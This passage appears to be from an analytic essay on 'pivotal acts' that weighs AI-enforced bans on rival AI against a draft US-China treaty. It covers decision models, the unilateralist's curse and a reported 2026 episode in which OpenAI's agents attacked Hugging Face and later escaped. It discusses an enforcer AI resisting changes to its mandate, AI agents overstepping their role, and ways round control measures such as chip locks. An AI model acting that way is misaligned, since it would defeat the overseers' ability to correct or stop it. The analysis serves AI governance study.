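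Bostrom also describes narrower protection. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a DNA synthesis machine. Under the draft AI treaty, chip owners would similarly keep their chips in monitored data centres and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Such measures restrict freedom much less, but they work only while the dangerous equipment is scarce.

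Surveillance that lets a government or AI see every crime before it happens also lets it see every protest. Bostrom says his considerations do not settle whether more surveillance is desirable. A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* defends him against the charge of offering a cure for everything, noting that he discusses the downsides and ties the strength of his argument to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. This probability should also affect how reversible the system is. Someone who thinks a black ball is possible but unlikely has good reason to prepare for surveillance, but much less reason to install a system that no later government could switch off.

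### The hurry that a ban leaves in place

Thomas Cederborg, who writes about alignment, argued in 2024 that shutting down every competing AI project might not give people much time to decide what they want from the future. He thinks that even without rivals, pressure to act quickly can arise among the people who remain in control. He calls this internal time pressure.

In one of his scenarios, a man named Dave launches an AI that permanently shuts down all unauthorised projects. The AI also guarantees that the next, far more powerful system will have exactly the goals its builders intend. The UN Security Council has approved the launch, and voters around the world will choose the goals, but internal pressure forces them to choose quickly. All the proposals are good except one, which adds up everyone's preferences after adjusting them to a common scale. Nobody has noticed that if this proposal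 won, people would live long and pleasant lives while humanity died out over a few dozen generations.

Dave's AI cannot warn them, because Dave designed it not to discuss the choice of goals in case it influenced the outcome. The designers also give a veto to a "last judge", a simulated mind that examines the result in advance, but this mind is so anxious and so reluctant to object that it approves. Cederborg concludes that people should study which goals to give an AI now, instead of counting on having time after a ban.

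The scenario assumes the deadline, so it shows that a rush could follow a successful ban, but not that one is likely. Still, a rush could have several plausible causes. The operators might grow old and want to see the result, or fear that their successors would choose differently. Patients might demand cures that only stronger AI could find. A ban that is expensive to enforce would also make its supporters impatient. Anyone who wants a long pause therefore has to plan for these pressures as well as for rivals.

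If nobody can change the rules of a permanent ban after the AI starts enforcing them, every dispute about the future has to be settled in a hurry while the operators are writing the AI's instructions, probably in secret and with rivals close behind. The ban would give people time to think, but only after the decisions that most needed thought had been made.

### A ban that governments could revise

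The draft treaty gives the same task to human institutions. The United States and China would run it through an executive council, which other powers could join. Every country would have 120 days to move its larger chip clusters into declared facilities, and would then have to update its register of them at least every 90 days. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list.

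The treaty's verification methods are designed on the assumption that governments will try to cheat. If the council agreed to inspect a suspicious site, the host country would have 24 hours to open it. Whistleblowers could apply for asylum abroad with their families. The United States and China would each run their own intelligence effort, and the treaty's technical body could not withhold information from either. Several of these methods depend on people who can become suspicious, refuse orders or talk to a journalist. Those people might also accept bribes, but a ban that relies on thousands of them is harder to secretly repurpose than one that relies on a single AI.

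The treaty would have no end date, but the council would hold a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions when alignment research has a record of solving its problems over several years, experts agree that the methods work, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed cautiously. They think a halt might last for decades. A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The others could still attack it if they had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence.

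This design makes mistakes hard to correct. The head of the technical body can tighten the training limit at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Until other countries join the council, the United States and China must agree on every such approval and every amendment. If they fall out, the training limit stays at the same number of operations, which produces more capable AI each year, so the ban weakens. A definition that is too broad also stays in place, and bystanders continue to suffer. The consensus requirement does, however, protect the treaty from governments that want to relax it for short-term reasons.

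Scher and his co-authors admit that the treaty might fail, and they name two threats to it, secret state programs and countries outside the agreement. Leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating a rival's hidden project and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. Iraq's nuclear program after the Osirak strike shows how much a determined state can hide from inspectors. A competent AI enforcer would probably leave fewer gaps. But governments could change or end the treaty if it turned out to be a mistake, while it may be impossible for anyone to change or stop the AI.

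They also answer the objection that their plan would help authoritarian governments. They accept that monitoring chips and researchers creates opportunities for abuse, but argue that the present course is worse because between one and ten people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. This argument is stronger against an AI-enforced ban than against a race in general, because the operators of a successful pivotal act would be such a group and would have disarmed everybody who might have restrained them.

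### Who can change the enforcer

An AI that obeys its operators is dangerous if the wrong people become its operators. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, which covers AGI in general, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that a misaligned AGI would probably seek power, since power helps with almost any goal, and might permanently disempower humanity. They also argue that the people who controlled an aligned AGI could use it to subjugate everyone else, because it would do what they wanted. They think it plausible that no human can be trusted with that much power.

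If the operators of an AI that enforces a permanent ban on rival AI can change its instructions, then a general, a thief with their passwords or an ambitious successor could change them too, and use the AI against political rivals. If nobody can change its instructions, nobody can capture it this way, but its makers' mistakes cannot be corrected. An enforcer built to preserve its mandate would also have a reason to resist changes to that mandate, whether from a usurper or from its own well-meaning designers.

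The better choice depends partly on how long the ban has to last. Suppose someone has a 1 percent chance each year of capturing a changeable enforcer, and an unchangeable one has a 30 percent chance of containing a serious error from the beginning. Suppose also that both outcomes are equally bad, and that operators who can correct errors do so promptly. The chance of capture within T years is

1 − 0.99^T

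which reaches 30 percent after about 35 years. With these invented numbers, the changeable enforcer is safer for a ban of ten or twenty years and the unchangeable one for a ban of a century. The risk of capture accumulates, while the chance of an original error is the same however long the ban lasts. Someone who wants only a temporary ban should therefore accept some risk of capture in exchange for the ability to correct mistakes.

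Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that some ways of aligning an AI could, in principle, reduce the risk of takeover without making misuse easier, but that many current techniques probably do make it easier. They put more hope in making systems robust, methods for controlling AI that may be misaligned, and especially good governance. For an AI enforcing a ban, good governance mostly means rules about who may change its instructions, and when.

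### Expiry dates, key-holders and limited mandates

The simplest remedy is to put an expiry date in the enforcer's instructions, making the ban temporary, as in Arbital's "nice case". But the danger would remain when the ban ended. If algorithms had kept improving threefold a year for ten years, a single H100 could then complete in five hours a training run that takes 10^24 operations today, and everyone who had waited could start on the same day. Companies would also hoard chips and staff as the date approached.

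A better version would loosen the limits in stages and let people stop the loosening at any stage. The default matters because a deadlock could restart the race if the ban ends unless renewed, or make the ban permanent if it continues until people end it. An expiry date would not help against a misaligned enforcer that prefers to stay in charge.

Several key-holders could share the power to change the instructions. Suppose there are five, and any three can approve a change. If each independently has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, there is just under a 1 percent chance that at least three are. If each has a 60 percent chance of supporting a needed correction, it passes 68 percent of the time. Requiring all five to agree would make capture almost impossible, but only 8 percent of needed corrections would pass. With two key-holders who must agree, as at the start of the draft treaty,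 36 percent would pass.

Real key-holders are not independent. They may work for the same government or belong to the same small community, and one threat could sway them all. Adding more key-holders also doesn't guarantee that any will object, as Cederborg's timid judge illustrates. Key-holders from rival states would be harder to corrupt together but would also find it harder to agree on a correction.

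The draft treaty suggests, but does not adopt, another arrangement. Chip makers could build every new AI chip with a lock that needs regular approval from several countries, and the chip would stop working if approval stopped. Operators could run the enforcer on such chips. A disagreement among those countries would then switch it off, which is safer than leaving a faulty enforcer running but ends the ban as abruptly as an expiry date would. A superhuman AI might also move to computers without locks, and it would have the skills to do so because its original task was breaking into rivals' machines.

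Finally, operators could limit the AI to finding and reporting forbidden training runs, and let people decide whether to act. A faulty definition then could not directly cause destruction as long as the AI stayed within its role, but OpenAI's agents did not stay within theirs in July 2026. People would still need their own inspectors to check a sample of the AI's reports.

A limited mandate works best when the ban is new. If a violator with 16 H100s needs two years to finish a forbidden run, a committee has time to examine the evidence, send inspectors and hear the accused. After ten years of threefold annual progress, the same run would take 18 minutes. The operators would then have to let the AI act before anyone had checked its judgment, or accept that some forbidden runs would finish before anyone intervened.

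## What the cases share, and when a failed attempt is worse than none

The table compares eight cases that each resemble part of a failed pivotal act, though none of them is one. The entries for burning every GPU, a sabotage campaign between nuclear powers over AI, and putting an AI in charge of a permanent ban are estimates or assumptions, because none of these has happened.

| Case | Share of the goal reached | Time to exposure | Retaliation | Displacement | Could the harm be undone? |
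|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning every GPU (imaginary) | Burning 90% buys 5 to 30 months | Minutes or hours | Possibly war, if a state took it for an attack | Surviving chips go into hiding | New chips in about 18 months |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | None of OpenAI's | Two days to expulsion, nine to identification | A lawsuit | Agents moved on to OpenAI's own systems | Mostly, within weeks |
| Stuxnet | Under 12% of the centrifuges | About a year | Attacks on American banks, perhaps Saudi Aramco | Little; Iran rebuilt at the same plant | Centrifuges yes, published code no |
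| Osirak, 1981 | The whole reactor, but not the ambition | Immediate | No military reply | A secret program of about 7,000 scientists | Only after Iraq lost a war |
| Strikes on Iran since 2025 | No known enrichment for 17 months | Immediate | Limited in 2025, heavy in 2026 | Unknown without inspectors | Buildings yes, inspection records only in part |
| Sabotage between nuclear powers (planned) | Months of delay, by its advocates' estimate | Hours, for a large attack | Anything up to nuclear war | Smaller, hidden sites | Not after a war |
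| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Altman out for five days | Immediate | Staff revolt; three directors lost their seats | 747 of 770 staff threatened to leave | The dismissal yes, the board's authority only in part |
| Permanent ban run by an AI (proposed) | All of it, by assumption | The ban is public | None, by assumption | Work moves to smaller computers | Not if nobody can change the instructions |

### Patterns and exceptions

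Attackers destroyed equipment much more easily than they ended programs. Israel destroyed all of Osirak in under two minutes, and ten years later Iraq was close to a bomb. Syria is the best counterexample because it is not known to have rebuilt its bombed reactor, but its program had barely begun.

Work can also move to other companies without going into hiding. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* offers a guess that overall progress would slow by less than 10 percent if one AI company dropped out of the race, because its researchers would take jobs elsewhere and cloud providers would rent its chips to other customers. Progress might even speed up, because the leading project would have more people and chips. The guess is about a company that stops voluntarily, but researchers would be just as free to move if an AI had wrecked their employer's computers.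 An operation that stopped only some rivals could therefore strengthen the ones it missed.

A pivotal act has to be both thorough and secret until it is nearly complete, and no case in the table managed both. The thorough attacks were public from the start, and Stuxnet, which stayed hidden for about a year, did little damage at a time. OpenAI's agents are a partial exception, because they attacked quickly and even OpenAI did not know for nine days that they were responsible. The record may make combining the two look harder than it is, since an operation that nobody ever discovered could not appear in it.

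Retaliation mostly fell on targets that were easy to reach, and it was heavier when the country under attack had more to lose. Iraq did not strike back at Israel in 1981, but it was already fighting a war with Iran and had little to spare. Its case is therefore weak evidence that China or the United States would not retaliate against an attempt to disarm them.

Physical damage was easier to repair than the loss of information or trust. Iran replaced its centrifuges, but nobody could take back Stuxnet's code or fully reconstruct what happened to Iran's uranium while inspectors were away. The OpenAI board's decision was quick to reverse because everyone could see it and the staff could threaten to leave. The permanent ban looks like the best case in most columns of the table, but the worst in the last column.

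### Judging the result and judging the decision

A failed attempt can leave the world worse off even though trying was reasonable, just as a patient can die in an operation that was the best available chance. A good outcome can also follow a bad decision. Iraq never built a bomb after Israel's 1981 raid on its reactor, but the Gulf War had a large part in that, so the outcome is little evidence of whether the raid was a good decision. It is more relevant to ask what Israel could have known about the reactor at the time.

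The OpenAI directors are easier to judge by what they knew at the time. They acted without a full inquiry, so their decision would have been badly prepared even if the staff had accepted it.

A failed pivotal act is worse than no attempt if it leaves the risk of catastrophe higher than it would have been otherwise. The decision to try depends on whether the average risk across all possible outcomes, including success, is lower than the risk without an attempt. An attempt can therefore be worth making even if failure would make things worse.

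### A simple model of the decision

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. An attempt has three possible results. It succeeds with probability s, which leaves a risk r of catastrophe from other causes. With probability m the AI turns out to be misaligned, which is always catastrophic. Otherwise the attempt fails in an ordinary way, through partial success or exposure, and the risk of catastrophe becomes F. The total risk from trying is

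rs + m + (1 − m − s)F

If B is the baseline risk, trying lowers the total risk when this sum is smaller than B. Provided that F is greater than r, that means

s > (m + (1 − m)F − B) / (F − r)

Let r be 10 percent and m be 20 percent. If the baseline risk is 30 percent and an ordinary failure raises it to 45 percent, the right-hand side is 0.26/0.35. Trying then lowers the total risk only if the chance of success exceeds about 74 percent. If the baseline risk is 90 percent and an ordinary failure raises it to 92 percent, the right-hand side is 0.036/0.82, and the chance of success only has to exceed about 4 percent.

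| Chance of success | Total risk if baseline is 30% and failure means 45% | Total risk if baseline is 90% and failure means 92% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 90% (just below the baseline) |
| 25% | 47% | 73% |
| 50% | 39% | 53% |
| 75% | 30% (just below the baseline) | 32% |

With even odds of success, the same operation raises the risk of catastrophe from 30 to 39 percent by an optimist's estimate and lowers it from 90 to 53 percent by a pessimist's. Yet the two almost agree about what the operation would do. Both think success would leave a 10 percent risk and that the AI has a 20 percent chance of being misaligned. Both also think an ordinary failure would cut the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about a fifth, from 70 to 55 percent for the optimist and from 10 to 8 percent for the pessimist. They disagree about the act because they disagree about what will happen if nobody acts. The optimist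 thinks catastrophe will probably be avoided anyway, so a failure could do a lot of harm, while the pessimist thinks there is little left to lose.

More evidence about Stuxnet or Osirak would not settle that disagreement. The historical cases bear on s and F, and an optimist and a pessimist could agree on both and still reach opposite conclusions. Changing either one's mind would take evidence about how likely an uncontrolled superintelligence is to be catastrophic, and about whether slower methods such as a treaty could work. A credible treaty would lower the pessimist's baseline risk and so raise the chance of success an attempt would need to be worthwhile. If the baseline fell to 50 percent and failure caused the same proportional loss, the attempt would need a 36 percent chance of success instead of 4 percent.

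The 20 percent chance of misalignment matters more to the optimist than the harm from an ordinary failure. If the AI were certain to be aligned, the optimist's threshold would fall from 74 percent to 43 percent. If the chance of misalignment were above about 22 percent, no attempt could help, because the danger from the AI would outweigh the danger the attempt was supposed to remove.

A pessimist would probably not accept the 20 percent figure. People who put the baseline risk at 90 percent usually do so because they think alignment is very hard, and in that case the AI that carries out the pivotal act is unlikely to be aligned either. If m is 80 percent, the pessimist's threshold rises only to about 10 percent. But if m is 95 percent, even an operation that succeeds whenever its AI is aligned leaves a total risk of 95.5 percent, which is worse than doing nothing. MIRI gave up on the idea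 for a similar reason.

The model leaves out several reasons against trying. It counts only catastrophes, so it omits the harm done to people by operations that don't cause one. It also omits responses to a failure, though a desperate government might respond by attempting a pivotal act of its own. And the group that estimates s is usually the one that built the AI and wants to use it.

It also treats the decision as now or never. If operators expect to understand their AI better in a year, they should compare attempting now with attempting later, when m could be smaller. Waiting has a downside if rivals are close behind. Still, a group that finds an attempt barely worthwhile today should usually check whether it would be clearly worthwhile in six months.

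### The unilateralist's curse

The model assumes one decision-maker, but several groups might be able to act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this makes a mistaken act more likely, even when every group cares only about the common good. Suppose that a pivotal act would in fact do more harm than good, and that each group capable of it has a probability p of wrongly concluding otherwise. If N groups judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

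1 − (1 − p)^N

If five groups each have an independent 10 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. Four of the five may have judged correctly, but their caution doesn't protect anyone from the fifth group's mistake.

The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Likewise, the group that goes ahead has the highest estimate of the act's value, and the highest of several honest estimates tends to be too high. For example, if four laboratories put the baseline risk at 30 percent and the fifth puts it at 90, the fifth decides for all of them.

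Bostrom and colleagues give several ways to lift the curse. A group can raise its threshold for acting. In their example, where errors follow a bell curve, a lone decision-maker should act whenever its estimate of the act's value is above zero, but each of four groups should act only if its estimate is one standard deviation above zero. Groups can also share their evidence, defer to existing laws, or hold a vote. If the five groups decided by majority vote, the chance of a mistaken act would fall from 41 percent to just under 1 percent, since at least three of them would have to make the same error.

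A group planning a pivotal act cannot easily put it to a vote, because asking for a vote would reveal the plan and invite an early strike. The paper describes a version that works in secret, in which each group imagines the vote and acts only if it expects to win. That would stop a laboratory that knows its views are unusual. But Bostrom and his co-authors point out that counting only those able to act leaves out some people who never developed the ability because they had already decided the act was wrong. Most safety-minded laboratories have presumably not built tools for destroying rivals' hardware, so a vote among those that have would lean towards using them.

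The 41 percent figure assumes independent judgments, but the groups read the same essays and hire from the same small community. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance that any of them acts wrongly would be only 10 percent, but a vote would offer no protection. There are also likely to be few capable groups at first, since Yudkowsky's argument is about the leading developer. With only one such group, the unilateralist's curse doesn't apply, and the risk is that group's own chance of being wrong.

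Critics also doubt that unilateral action has a bad record. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whom their contemporaries opposed. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this concession central to its case. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember successes better than failures such as Thomas Austin's release of English rabbits in Australia in 1859, and that other pressures to conform may have kept unilateral action below its best level in the past. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects to a common reading of the theory, arguing that the curse is a problem for people who ignore their own fallibility rather than for everyone who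 acts alone.

The historical objection is reasonable for leaks and scientific heresies, but it is weak support for a pivotal act. Societies benefited from dissidents because thousands of them tried things, most of the failures did limited harm, and others could copy what worked. There would be too few pivotal acts for anyone to select the best ones this way.

The curse also applies to anyone who can block a good plan alone, so it is not an argument for inaction. If a treaty needs five states and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing, it fails 41 percent of the time. Rendall and colleagues also apply the curse to building superintelligence, where the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. A pivotal act is meant to solve that problem, so the curse is a reason to worry both about the race and about anyone who would end it alone. Rendall and colleagues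 also describe a more hopeful counterpart, in which one state finds a way to align AI and shares it. Others are likely to adopt it, since no state wants a rival to lose control. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### Could a visible failure help?

The model is based on the assumption that an ordinary failure raises the risk. But a frightening failure that people survive might instead persuade governments and companies to cooperate. Two examples support this. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a ban on most nuclear tests that August. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, states adopted a convention that obliges them to warn each other of nuclear accidents.

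The missile crisis led to both a hotline and an arms race. It persuaded Soviet leaders that they must not be so far behind again, and within a decade they had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles.

For AI, the best test so far is what followed the Hugging Face attack. By 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories wanted the means to arrange a pause, rather than a pause itself, because no company or country would slow down alone. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement.

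The timing fits the warning theory, and some people said the attack had changed their minds. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi wrote that before the attack he had thought it premature to slow AI development deliberately, but that afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might have to halt its work to fix severe misalignment.

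But the movement had started before the attack. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. Axios reported that on 4 June Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. *Pacing the Frontier* does not mention Hugging Face. Its reason for urgency is that companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Anthropic based its endorsement on its own research into AI that improves itself, published a month earlier.

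The signatures also suggest that existing beliefs mattered more than closeness to the accident, though the attack may still have made some people readier to sign. According to a count that thezvi quotes, about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed by 28 July, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff. If the attack had been the main cause, one might expect the most alarm at OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out. The comparison is rough, because the staff totals came from LinkedIn and Anthropic has long attracted people who worry about AI.

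A more hostile explanation is that advocates planned the whole campaign. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, alleges a "premeditated effort" through political committees, foundations and nonprofits to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Organised advocacy is compatible with a real change of opinion, since campaigners need events that make people listen. If the organisers drafted the statement before July, the attack cannot have caused it, but it could still account for many of the signatures. The dates on which people agreed to sign would help to separate the effect of the attack from that of the advocacy.

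The case for a link between the attack and diplomacy is weaker. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, during President Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) said the agreement followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation. Yet less than two weeks earlier Trump had dismissed the danger of AI destroying humanity as a hoax, so alarm in the White House is an unlikely explanation. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution offers another, that Trump has more freedom to approve talks because he is confident the United States is ahead.

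If Chan is right, strength did more than fear to make this cooperation possible. A failed pivotal act would threaten that condition by showing at least one of the two governments that it was not secure.

The agreement is modest. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, and that American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the two leaders met. In November, before further talks that Trump and Xi planned for the 18th and 19th, The Straits Times reported that experts were still asking what would count as an incident and who would answer the line at each end. Chan considered an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher also quoted by the newspaper, called a hotline potentially a step in the right direction, but said it was unclear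 how either government could convince the other that a similar break-in was not deliberate.

LaRoche's doubt is especially serious for a pivotal act, which would be deliberate. The two companies could cooperate after the Hugging Face attack because nobody had ordered it, and the same is true of Chernobyl. When somebody did order an attack, the target cooperated less. Iraq deceived inspectors after the Osirak raid, and Iran shut them out after 2025. Iran's interim nuclear agreement of 2013 is a possible exception, but it is unclear how much Stuxnet contributed to it. The events of July 2026 are therefore evidence that an accident can encourage cooperation among people who already worried about accidents, but much weaker evidence that an exposed attack would encourage cooperation between the attacker and the victim.

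Suppose, in the model, that an attempt has even odds of success and the baseline risk is 30 percent. Trying then lowers the total risk only if the warning from an ordinary failure nearly halves the risk, to below about 17 percent. In the three months after the attack, AI developers adopted stricter monitoring and two governments agreed to set up a telephone line, but OpenAI's agents escaped again in September. Nobody can say how much these events changed the risk, or what would have happened in 2026 without the attack.

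Even if warnings work that well, there are safer ways to get them. Laboratories can show officials what their systems can do, as Critch suggested, and AISI's simulated networks let testers watch an AI attack the wrong target without real victims. Such demonstrations frighten people less than a real attack, and politicians may ignore them, but they give nobody a reason to retaliate.
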